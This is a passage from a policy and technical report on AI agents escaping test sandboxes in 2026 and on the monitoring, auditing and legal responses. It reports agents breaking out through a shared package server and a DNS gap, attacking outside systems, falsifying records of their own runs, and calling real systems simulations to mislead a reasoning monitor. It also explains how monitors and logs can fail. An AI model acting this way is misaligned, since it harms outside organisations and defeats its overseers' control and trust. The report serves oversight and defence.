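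But the 35 seconds cover only the last step. If the alert takes 30 minutes and the teams use all of their allotted time, the agent has about an hour after the system first surfaces the problem. Fifteen outside systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package in less time than that. In the clearest case, when OpenAI's monitoring detects that a model in the research environment has reached the internet, the system is meant to avoid this wait by stopping the job automatically and calling the security team. A program that the agent has already started might keep running after the model stops producing output, so a tester who copies this design should also close the sandbox and its network connections.

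### Two tests of the monitoring

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible, since the agents had been misbehaving conspicuously for days, but it does not establish that the earlier victims would have escaped. The breach began on the morning of 11 July, so an alert on the morning of 10 July would just about fit the estimate. By then the agents had been on the internet since 8 July and had already taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal. The July incident is also an easy test of the new system, because OpenAI built it knowing exactly what the agents had done.

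The September failure is better evidence, because nobody had designed the monitors around it. The agent, working on a training task that involved searching for information, sent its question to an outside chatbot. It reached the internet through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. Nearly every program on a network uses DNS, so it can defeat several layers in the same way as a shared package server. That one gap was enough, even though OpenAI had set the standard in August that no single compromise should be enough to reach the internet.

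Detection worked well. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the stop that should have followed failed, and two and a half hours is five times as long as the August rule allows for a decision. Although this was a single, fairly mild incident, it suggests that OpenAI had become much better at noticing a breach before it became good at ending one. Control Room addresses that weakness directly.

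From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new training run with more work on alignment. It now trains frontier models with no live internet access, which it calls the responsible way to train them.

Monitoring will always miss some cases, partly because a model's reasoning does not always show its motives accurately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged this in comments reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

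### Blocking an action or stopping the run

Anthropic's main new safeguard, its blocking classifier, acts earlier in the process than OpenAI's monitoring.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the system looks for | Many kinds of misbehaviour, over the whole run | Aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to escape, unexpected internet access |
| First response | An alert to staff, or an automatic stop in serious cases | Blocking the action |
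| Where it applies | All use of frontier models in research, and in staff's work | Evaluations and reinforcement learning, with most other internal use by agents to follow |
| Main weakness | Harm can happen before the stop | It can miss harm of a kind it does not look for |

A blocking classifier has to decide quickly, usually without the slower investigators that OpenAI can use. Its mistakes also affect the measurement, because an agent may fail a task it could have solved if the classifier wrongly blocks a legitimate command. A tester can partly correct for this by counting the blocked actions in each run and reading the transcripts of runs with many.

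Anthropic's retrospective tests give some idea of what such a system would have caught. The monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning, and was misled by its talk of a simulation, flagged only about 1% of the actions. The run contained well over a thousand actions, so even this monitor would have raised ten or more flags. Pausing the run at the first flag would probably have stopped Mythos 5, whereas blocking only the flagged actions would have let the other 99% through. But pausing at every flag is practical only if harmless runs produce very few, and Anthropic's figures for this one transcript don't show whether they do.

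The result is also relevant to OpenAI, whose investigators read reasoning and actions together and might accept the same excuses. The activation classifiers may help because they don't depend on the text, but the reviewing model could still dismiss a correct warning from them. Two monitors provide much more protection if either can trigger a pause on its own.

Anthropic has also tightened its own infrastructure. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company now blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, is retiring old services and has cut the number of accounts that can reach model weights or customer data. Default blocking would not have prevented Anthropic's summer incidents, which happened in outside environments, but it closes a similar route out of the company's own clusters.

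### Review before each wider use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages, with different safeguards in each. A model must pass a safety review, which assesses both the model and its safeguards, before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Only the closed environment | Isolation and monitoring |
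| Use by staff | The internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | Alignment, misuse classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever its users connect it to | Alignment, misuse classifiers and investigation of users afterwards |

OpenAI relies on isolation in the first stage because it cannot yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. Before letting staff use a model, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays recorded coding sessions to see how it tends to behave. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor, which depends partly on whether the model writes down its intention to cheat. Staff use the model with the same misuse classifiers as the public version, and those using the coding product Codex normally have to leave its automatic review of risky actions turned on.

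The step from the first stage to the second is very large, as OpenAI acknowledges. A model that has never had a live internet connection gets one, along with access to the company's messages and code. The evidence for allowing this comes mainly from closed environments and, as with a simulation, the model may act differently once its surroundings are real. Reviewers could reduce the risk by dividing the step. For example, they could give a few employees a version that can read internal code but not reach the internet, then add the connection some weeks later.

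The people who decide also work for the company or sit on a board connected with it. 日本時事新聞 reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI uses outside testers for its most capable models, but only before public release, when staff have already been using the model on live systems.

### A safety case for a test

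Safety cases usually concern deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them in terms of whether a system is safe enough to put into use in a particular setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the pause, applies them earlier, to training. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of past misalignment.

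A safety case begins with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims that someone can check. The table applies this to a test like OpenAI's in July, using illustrative claims that do not come from OpenAI.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What the July test would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| No agent can reach an outside system | The network rules in force, and long escape attempts that failed | Everything depended on one package server |
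| One run cannot affect another | A file left in one run does not appear in the next | Many runs shared a store and a login |
| Staff would stop a bad run in time | Planted violations, timed from the act to the halt | An alert in June had not led to a stop |
| The information justifies the remaining risk | A written reason, approved by somebody outside the team | Safer conditions would have answered the question |

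The second row shows the method's main advantage. OpenAI had set up the shared login itself, so nobody had to discover a flaw to see that the runs were connected. If somebody had been required to defend the claim that the runs were separate, a short check would have shown it was false.

The first row is harder. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and a safety case written on 1 July might have cited that test in good faith, making an argument that looked sound but was wrong. A long document can also make people more confident than the evidence warrants, especially if the team that wants to run the test writes it. Reviewers therefore need to spend their time trying to find flaws in the argument, for example by asking what else would fail if a given service did.

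OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. This caution is fair for claims that a model is aligned, but it applies much less to claims about a network, which engineers can test in ordinary ways. A tester could start with the network claims.

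### What the changes cost

OpenAI stopped work four times in about ten weeks, for overlapping periods.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the July incident | Frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet | The break-in |
| Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | To strengthen and attack-test the environment and extend monitoring |
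| On hold as of 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To gather evidence from smaller runs first |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | The DNS failure |

OpenAI restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then assessed the other work case by case. On 18 August, many jobs were still waiting to move to the new environment, with priority given to safety and alignment research. OpenAI wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI later described pausing its most capable models as a competitive cost.

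Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, not to OpenAI's total computing, and the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. A company with a fixed number of machines would get only about 83% as much monitored work out of them (1 ÷ 1.2), a loss equal to almost nine weeks a year. Monitoring may therefore reduce output more than the pauses, which attracted far more attention.

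Anthropic stopped less of its work than OpenAI did. It paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly halted its own, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. In an August risk report, it argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Some of the difference is reasonable, because OpenAI's failures occurred in the research infrastructure where it also trains its models, while Anthropic's worst incidents began in other organisations' test environments.

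The loss of realism is harder to measure. Cached pages don't change, accept logins or answer questions, so an agent trained on them gets no practice with live sites and the people behind them. The agent may also infer from a missing page that its surroundings are artificial. Anthropic suspects that training in simulations makes its models quicker to assume they are in one, and an offline training environment could have the same effect. This matters because the habit of calling real systems fake contributed to Anthropic's incidents. A developer could test for the effect by training two copies of a small model, one on cached pages and one with supervised access to consenting live sites, and comparing how often each calls a real session simulated. For most training, though, a model can learn to find and use information nearly as well from saved pages as from live ones, so the loss seems worth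 accepting.

### Whether the burden matches the model

OpenAI's August rules varied with a model's capability and the type of work. The strictest isolation applied to Astra, to the company's specialised cyber models and to all other cyber-related work. OpenAI required monitoring for training and evaluations with tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach. Astra got the heaviest controls because OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached Critical, the top level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework.

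OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical capability, whether or not the company plans to release it, while the rule for the lower level, High, concerns deployment. This left a gap for a model below Critical that OpenAI meant to use only for research, and most of July's attackers ran on such a model. The Sol threshold seems to close that gap, since the research model was about the same size as Sol.

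By November, the grading had become simpler. OpenAI monitored all research use of frontier models, and Control Room covered all such jobs. The burden is now largely the same for all frontier-model research, though lighter rules may still apply to smaller models.

Grading models by ability saves money, but ability does not fully predict risk. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police because it had a live connection and a badly designed task. Ratings can also come late. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and confirmed it on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, so in the meantime its staff were working with a model whose level they did not know. It is safer to treat a new model as if it were at the highest level it could plausibly reach until tests show otherwise.

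A closed network is expensive to build but cheap to use for each additional model, so there is little reason to exempt weaker ones. The cost of monitoring, however, grows with every run. Developers could therefore isolate all their tests and vary the monitoring, using the full 20% for a model that can find new security flaws and a much cheaper check for a small model in a sealed sandbox.

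## METR's investigations: auditing a test from outside

Most public information about the 2026 incidents comes from the organisations that ran the tests. The main exception is METR's August report on OpenAI. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records and questioning staff. The terms OpenAI offered strongly affected what they could find out.

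### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. For this visit and a second in early August, it gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete. OpenAI invited the team back in mid-August and used a simpler rule to choose transcripts, supplying all 1,196 from ExploitGym runs between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the agents' main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

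METR revised its report substantially after each return visit. Until the third visit, for example, the investigators mistook an agent's name that recurred in the messages for a phase of some project. The first set of transcripts was also biased because it had been selected for signs of intrusion. Such transcripts help to reconstruct an attack, but they give little idea of how many agents did not take part.

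METR checked its final set of transcripts by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that it had only a bit over 90% of that activity on record because many transcripts had gaps. This is a good check because it compares two sets of records, but it cannot detect an agent that never wrote to the board.

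The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind most of the attack, so the investigators could not replay its decisions as Anthropic later did with its own models.

Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One copy overlooked a large part of the data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The copies tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR checked what it could by hand but still had to rely on their analysis a good deal.

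METR probably could not have avoided this. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript, or more than 30 working years for the whole set. Since Sol had taken part in the attack, an easy improvement would be to give a sample of the same transcripts to another developer's model.

### What the agreement left out

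OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement listed seven questions. Six resemble questions that METR had published on 28 July as a guide for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour.

Nearly all the questions concern the agents: which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they hid anything. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. METR therefore did not examine why staff let a run continue after the alert in June, which is probably what another tester would most like to know. The report is a very thorough investigation of the agents but only a partial audit of the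 test.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in METR's private report, and removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. METR could tell readers whether the redactions mattered, and it states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

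SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check an AI company. The essay is about Anthropic, but its objections also apply to METR's work at OpenAI. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

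In its defence, METR notes that it took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. It also argues that its work depends on good relations with developers, and that a developer expecting to be punished for openness will keep investigators out next time. METR acknowledges that this concern affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

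That admission supports the critics, because an investigator who needs another invitation has a reason to be lenient with the company that invited it. Even so, the report contradicted OpenAI's first public account of what the agents were after and described at length how they had tried to deceive their scorer. Gyges is more convincing about authority. METR got the fuller set of transcripts because OpenAI chose to supply it, and a less cooperative company could have refused.

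### Wider access at Anthropic

By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents in Irregular's environments. The agreement allows METR to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information with it. METR can therefore examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, which was out of scope at OpenAI. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it thinks necessary.

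A broader arrangement followed in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" to help close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. According to Сизов's Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools.

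METR has also worked under much narrower terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked the review altogether, but it made no redactions.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal report | Anything, including the whole review |
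| Investigation at OpenAI | Records that OpenAI supplied, and interviews with staff | Any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms |
| Employee-like access at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Only narrow kinds of information fixed beforehand, such as customer data and model designs |

Under the October arrangement, METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

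Wide access does not guarantee that the public learns much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a wider right than the one it had described three weeks earlier. The assessment covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, an obvious trade secret. A report on a badly configured test should need fewer redactions, because a rival gains little from learning that somebody left a network open.

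Neither METR's review of the Anthropic incidents nor the one planned with AISI appears to have come out yet. Neither was on METR's list of updates on 23 November, but the list also omits the OpenAI report, so their absence is weak evidence. If the first eight weeks at Anthropic began when the company announced the agreement, they ended in early November, so an extension seems likely.

In August, AISI was still working out the scope of METR's review. On 23 October, two studies by interested parties appeared instead. Järviniemi and colleagues work for AISI, which designed the test, and Anthropic, which made the model, published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two organisations have different reasons to be defensive, so their agreement on basic facts, such as the count of nine affected runs out of 43, is more convincing. But both studies concentrate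 on the model's alignment, and neither replaces an outside review of how AISI approved and monitored the test.

### What a search of old records can prove

Anthropic found another incident while preparing for METR's investigation. In July, it had searched 141,006 runs and found three sets of incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a group of runs the search had missed, which also had internet access. One of them was the January run by the early version of Opus 4.6.

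The July search covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. But the incidents had happened because Anthropic was wrong about which tests could reach the internet, so a search based on the same belief could easily repeat the mistake. Anthropic had also relied on an AI agent for the search, because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. Its staff looked again because they had to hand over complete records to someone else.

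The second search did not start from that belief. It covered about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found the four known sets of incidents again but nothing else as severe.

Anyone with the transcript can confirm an incident that such a search finds. But a result of no incidents is only as reliable as the choice of records, the information in them and the search's ability to recognise an incident. Anthropic's second search greatly improved the choice of records.

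The search's ability to recognise incidents is less certain. It found all four known cases, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would do the same about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. A better check would be to have outsiders invent 60 incidents of different kinds and hide them among the real transcripts. If the search found all 60, Anthropic could be 95% confident that the search catches at least 95% of incidents like those (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05).

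Evaluators have the same problem with their own tests. On 31 August, METR (2026) rightly qualified its findings, writing that it had done an initial scan of its evaluations and "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Why auditors need logs that the agent cannot reach

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 (about 7%) of the roughly 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments. METR looked for subtler falsifications and found none, but it cannot rule them out, because a good one would be hard to spot in the transcript itself.

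METR also could not rule out that agents had materially changed the messages on the message board. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that stored them. METR thinks such changes are unlikely, partly because agents had little reason to make them.

A record that passes through a machine the agent controls is only as trustworthy as that machine. An auditor therefore needs other records of the same events, made and stored where the agent has no access:

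- the network's log of every connection that left the test
- the log of the service that runs the model, which has the commands the model asked for
- the outer machine's log of the programs that actually ran
- the logs of any shared service, such as a package store

The auditor can then match the transcript against the outer machine's log. If the transcript shows a harmless command and the outer machine recorded a different program at that moment, someone should find out why. This requires consistent timestamps in both records. OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. It could check its estimates against only 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

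The tester should also store the logs under an account that can add entries but not change or delete them, and the people running the test should not have the password. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record what agents do as security-critical infrastructure. Records kept by the organisations whose systems the agents reached are also useful, since neither the agent nor the tester can easily edit them. Hugging Face's date for cutting the agents off, 13 July, matches what METR saw in the transcripts.

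### What a clean set of runs can prove

Suppose a tester with good logs does n runs and finds no incident. If the runs are independent and each has a chance p of an incident, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 5%. If p were any higher, the tester would see at least one incident more than 95% of the time.

Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

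Ten of AISI's 122 runs in July contained unsanctioned actions. Even if all 122 had been clean and independent, the true rate could have been about 2.5%. At that rate, 10,000 later runs would produce about 250 incidents. A tester needs about 30,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

A single incident in 30,000 runs raises the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. The tester would then need roughly 47,000 runs in total, with no second incident, to bring it back down to 1 in 10,000.

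The same arithmetic limits what spot checks can add to a search of old records. In Anthropic's second search, a simple scan for signs of internet access excluded about 472 million transcripts, which Claude then did not read. If people read 3,000 of these at random and found nothing, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or about 470,000 incidents. The true number is surely far smaller, but random reading cannot show that.

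These bounds apply only to the conditions of the runs, so a tester who changes the model, the prompt, the time limit or the network has to start counting again.

### When runs are not independent

Doing 30,000 ten-hour runs one after another would take 34 years, so testers do many at once. One agent may then find what another has left behind, as happened at OpenAI and AISI.

Suppose a tester does 30 batches of 1,000 runs, and the runs in each batch share a package store. In 1% of batches, one agent finds a way out and leaves instructions, and 700 agents in that batch end up attacking an outsider. The chance that all 30 batches are clean is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. In that case, the tester would apply the formula to 30,000 clean runs and report a rate below 1 in 10,000, when the true average is 70 in 10,000 (1% of 700 in 1,000).

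Counting runs is a mistake when the agents within a batch succeed or fail together. The tester has only 30 observations, so the chance of an incident per batch could be as high as 3/30, or 10%. For estimating how often a mass attack starts, OpenAI's July runs are close to a single observation, even though they involved tens of thousands of agents.

Runs can also depend on one another without any contact between them. Opus 4.7 attacked the same business in four runs because those runs shared a task, an open network and a company name. Another thousand runs of that task would have provided little information about other tasks.

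A tester can remove the shared traces by giving each run its own machines and package store, and can make the runs less alike by using a wide range of tasks. A published result should give the number of separate environments and different tasks alongside the number of runs. An auditor who sees 30,000 runs, one package store and five tasks will know not to treat the runs as independent and divide three by 30,000.

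### Proposals for auditors and their access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. According to the passage SE Gyges quotes, the evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges objects that a government regulator has power over a bank, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

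METR's July guide sets out which questions outside investigators should answer after an incident, what access they might need and how they should share the results. Some of these questions, such as whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, require experiments as well as records and were beyond the scope of the OpenAI agreement.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, doubts that formal auditing is the right model yet. Cotra's personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. It says outsiders should instead investigate as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other companies can copy what works and readers can judge whether the evaluators did a good job. Cotra concedes that redactions and limited staff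 make this harder, and that METR's report on OpenAI did not include its prompts or code.

Letting readers see the evidence is a good answer to the worry about friendly evaluators, because readers then need to trust the evaluator less. Auditing in the strict sense could still start with test environments, because claims about an environment's network are much easier to check than claims about a model's alignment.

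METR's three sets of terms form a rough scale of access, from reading a document, to getting records on request, to working much like an employee. A sensible rule would match the evaluator's access to the harm the test could do to outsiders. For a small model in a sealed sandbox, an evaluator could read the specification and the results of the network check. A test with reduced safeguards and any outbound access would justify the highest level. The following table illustrates how the rule would apply to that second kind of test, though neither METR nor Anthropic has proposed it.

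| When | What to inspect | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The network rules, every shared service, the exact prompt, and the written reason for any outside connection | An outside engineer with a login to the environment |
| Before | Whether the monitors catch planted violations and whether staff respond | Outside specialists who attack the monitoring |
| During | Alerts, the log of outside connections, and each decision to let a run continue | A duty officer from outside the test team, with an embedded evaluator able to see the same screen |
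| After | All transcripts and the independent logs, including those of runs that looked normal | Outside investigators, who choose the sample themselves |
| After | The model itself, for replays in a closed environment | The same investigators, on the developer's machines |
| After | Signs of contact in the logs of any system the agents reached | The organisation that owns the system |

The second row has a precedent. Over three weeks, one METR employee and one Redwood employee attacked OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents, and a METR employee did the same at Anthropic in March. METR reports that the testers found several new vulnerabilities in each exercise. Three weeks of one or two people's time is little compared with the harm a break-in could cause.

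The largest gap is the lack of inspection during a run. METR has investigated incidents only afterwards, when an auditor can explain harm but not prevent it. An evaluator who saw an alert like the one OpenAI's staff received in June would also need a way to act on it. The contract could require a run to stop when the evaluator objects and to restart only after a named executive has signed a statement of the reason. This would not satisfy Gyges, because the developer would still make the final decision, but the executive would have to take responsibility for it.

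OpenAI had good reason to lock away a model that had just led a mass break-in, and keeping it available for investigators to replay would also have meant guarding it. A sealed copy that only a few named people can run, on machines with no outside connection, would preserve the evidence at a modest risk.

Evaluators with wide access also become targets. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. An organisation that held logins and transcripts from several developers would be worth much more effort to attack. It is therefore safer for evaluators to work on the developer's own laptops, as they do at Anthropic, and take away only their notes.

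## What laws and regulators require of test conditions

The EU and California require developers of frontier models to assess very large risks and report serious incidents. Neither has a rule written to keep tests from harming outsiders. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, it relied on older, more general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

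### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into detailed commitments on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

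According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires signatories to draw out a model's abilities with methods that match those of likely attackers and the model's expected use. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is comparably safe to one already assessed or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what these evaluators should receive, including the versions of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. For smaller tests during development, the Code allows "lighter-touch model evaluations that need not adhere to Appendix 3", the part with the strict requirements.

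The Code has much less on containment. Its security commitments mainly protect the model from theft and leaks. They mention sandboxes, but as a way to stop a model from copying itself out. The security rules for outside evaluators likewise protect the developer's secrets rather than third parties' servers.

The Code also has a principle of proportionality, under which the assessment and reduction of systemic risks "should be proportionate to the risks". This mostly determines how much scrutiny and documentation are required of a developer. It does not cover whether a particular test needs its internet connection, so a developer could document a dangerous model thoroughly and still expose outsiders to unnecessary risk.

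According to the law firm BCLP, the deadline for reporting is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. To encourage openness, the Code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". It also warns that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before anyone notices an incident, so it expects developers to keep records beforehand. OpenAI lost evidence in this way in July, when it replaced its package server and erased the agents' messages.

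### California's Frontier AI Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them, but sets no standard for how realistic or well contained a test must be. Each framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Developers must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

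This approach makes a developer's promises enforceable, but a developer that promises little about test environments owes little.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if it creates an imminent risk of death or injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Loss of control and theft of or tampering with a model's weights count only if somebody dies or is physically injured. None of the incidents in 2026 came close to these thresholds.

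The remaining kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Act excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", since a simulation built to provoke deception would otherwise produce many reports. The exclusion probably doesn't cover the July test, because OpenAI designed it to measure hacking. Some agents tried to falsify the records of their own runs, so OpenAI arguably had to report. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and that this showed no increase in catastrophic risk. The public cannot easily find out what OpenAI decided, because the Act exempts these reports from California's public records law.

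### Voluntary arrangements in Washington and London

The US federal government relies on a "voluntary framework", called for by a June 2026 executive order, that gives it access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it has any requirements for realism, containment or reporting. Thirty days is also a short time to prepare a closed environment for a new model, which makes standard environments that testers have already checked more valuable.

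AISI, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statutory duties or powers of its own. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and no statute on AI testing sets out how it must contain one. It chose to adopt its new policy on internet access and could choose to relax it. General laws, such as those on computer misuse and data protection, still apply to its work.

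### Which duties applied in July

The Hugging Face break-in shows what these rules cover at each stage.

| Stage | EU Code | California's Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before: OpenAI sets up the test | Evaluate rigorously, with methods that match real attackers | Publish a framework that covers internal use, and follow it |
| During: an alert on 27 June shows agents reaching other systems | Reassess the safety framework if a near miss suggests that the risks are unacceptable | Nothing specific, apart from what the framework promised |
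| After: OpenAI learns on 20 July that it was the source | Report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, by 25 July | Report within 15 days, by 4 August, if the incident qualifies |

The duties in the EU column may not have applied to most of the attacking agents, which ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. The AI Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market, although the Code expects developers to manage risks during development too. These provisions are consistent if the developer later releases the model, but a model intended only for internal research may fall outside both. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission also could not begin to enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, which was 20 days after Hugging Face cut the agents off.

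The middle row matters most because it covers the time when somebody could still have prevented the break-in. Neither set of rules specifically required OpenAI's staff to stop the run after the June alert or to tell anyone outside the company. If the Code's five-day deadline had applied to near misses, OpenAI would have had to report by 2 July, nine days before the break-in. A regulator might not have acted in time, but somebody at OpenAI would have had to explain in the report why the run was still going.

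### A duty to test without a duty to contain

The EU rules push testers towards the conditions that made the 2026 incidents dangerous. A signatory that follows them closely will remove safeguards, supply an attacker's tools and give outside evaluators the least restricted version of its model. These are good ways to measure ability, but no equally specific duty requires the signatory to protect outsiders during the tests. A developer short of time will turn first to the requirements that a regulator can check.

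The duties also apply mostly to developers, but AISI ran the test that led to the attack on the software maintainer, and Irregular built the environments in Anthropic's incidents. A developer can pass requirements on to them only by contract, as Anthropic now does.

Regulators may be able to close part of the gap without a new law. The Code names loss of control as a systemic risk, and it calls for "purposive interpretation" because AI develops so fast. The Commission could therefore treat a poorly contained test environment for a very capable model as a failure to manage that risk. But a break-in at one company, though serious for that company, is probably too small to count as systemic. A developer could reasonably object that the Commission was applying a rule about catastrophes to ordinary break-ins.

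### California's lawsuit

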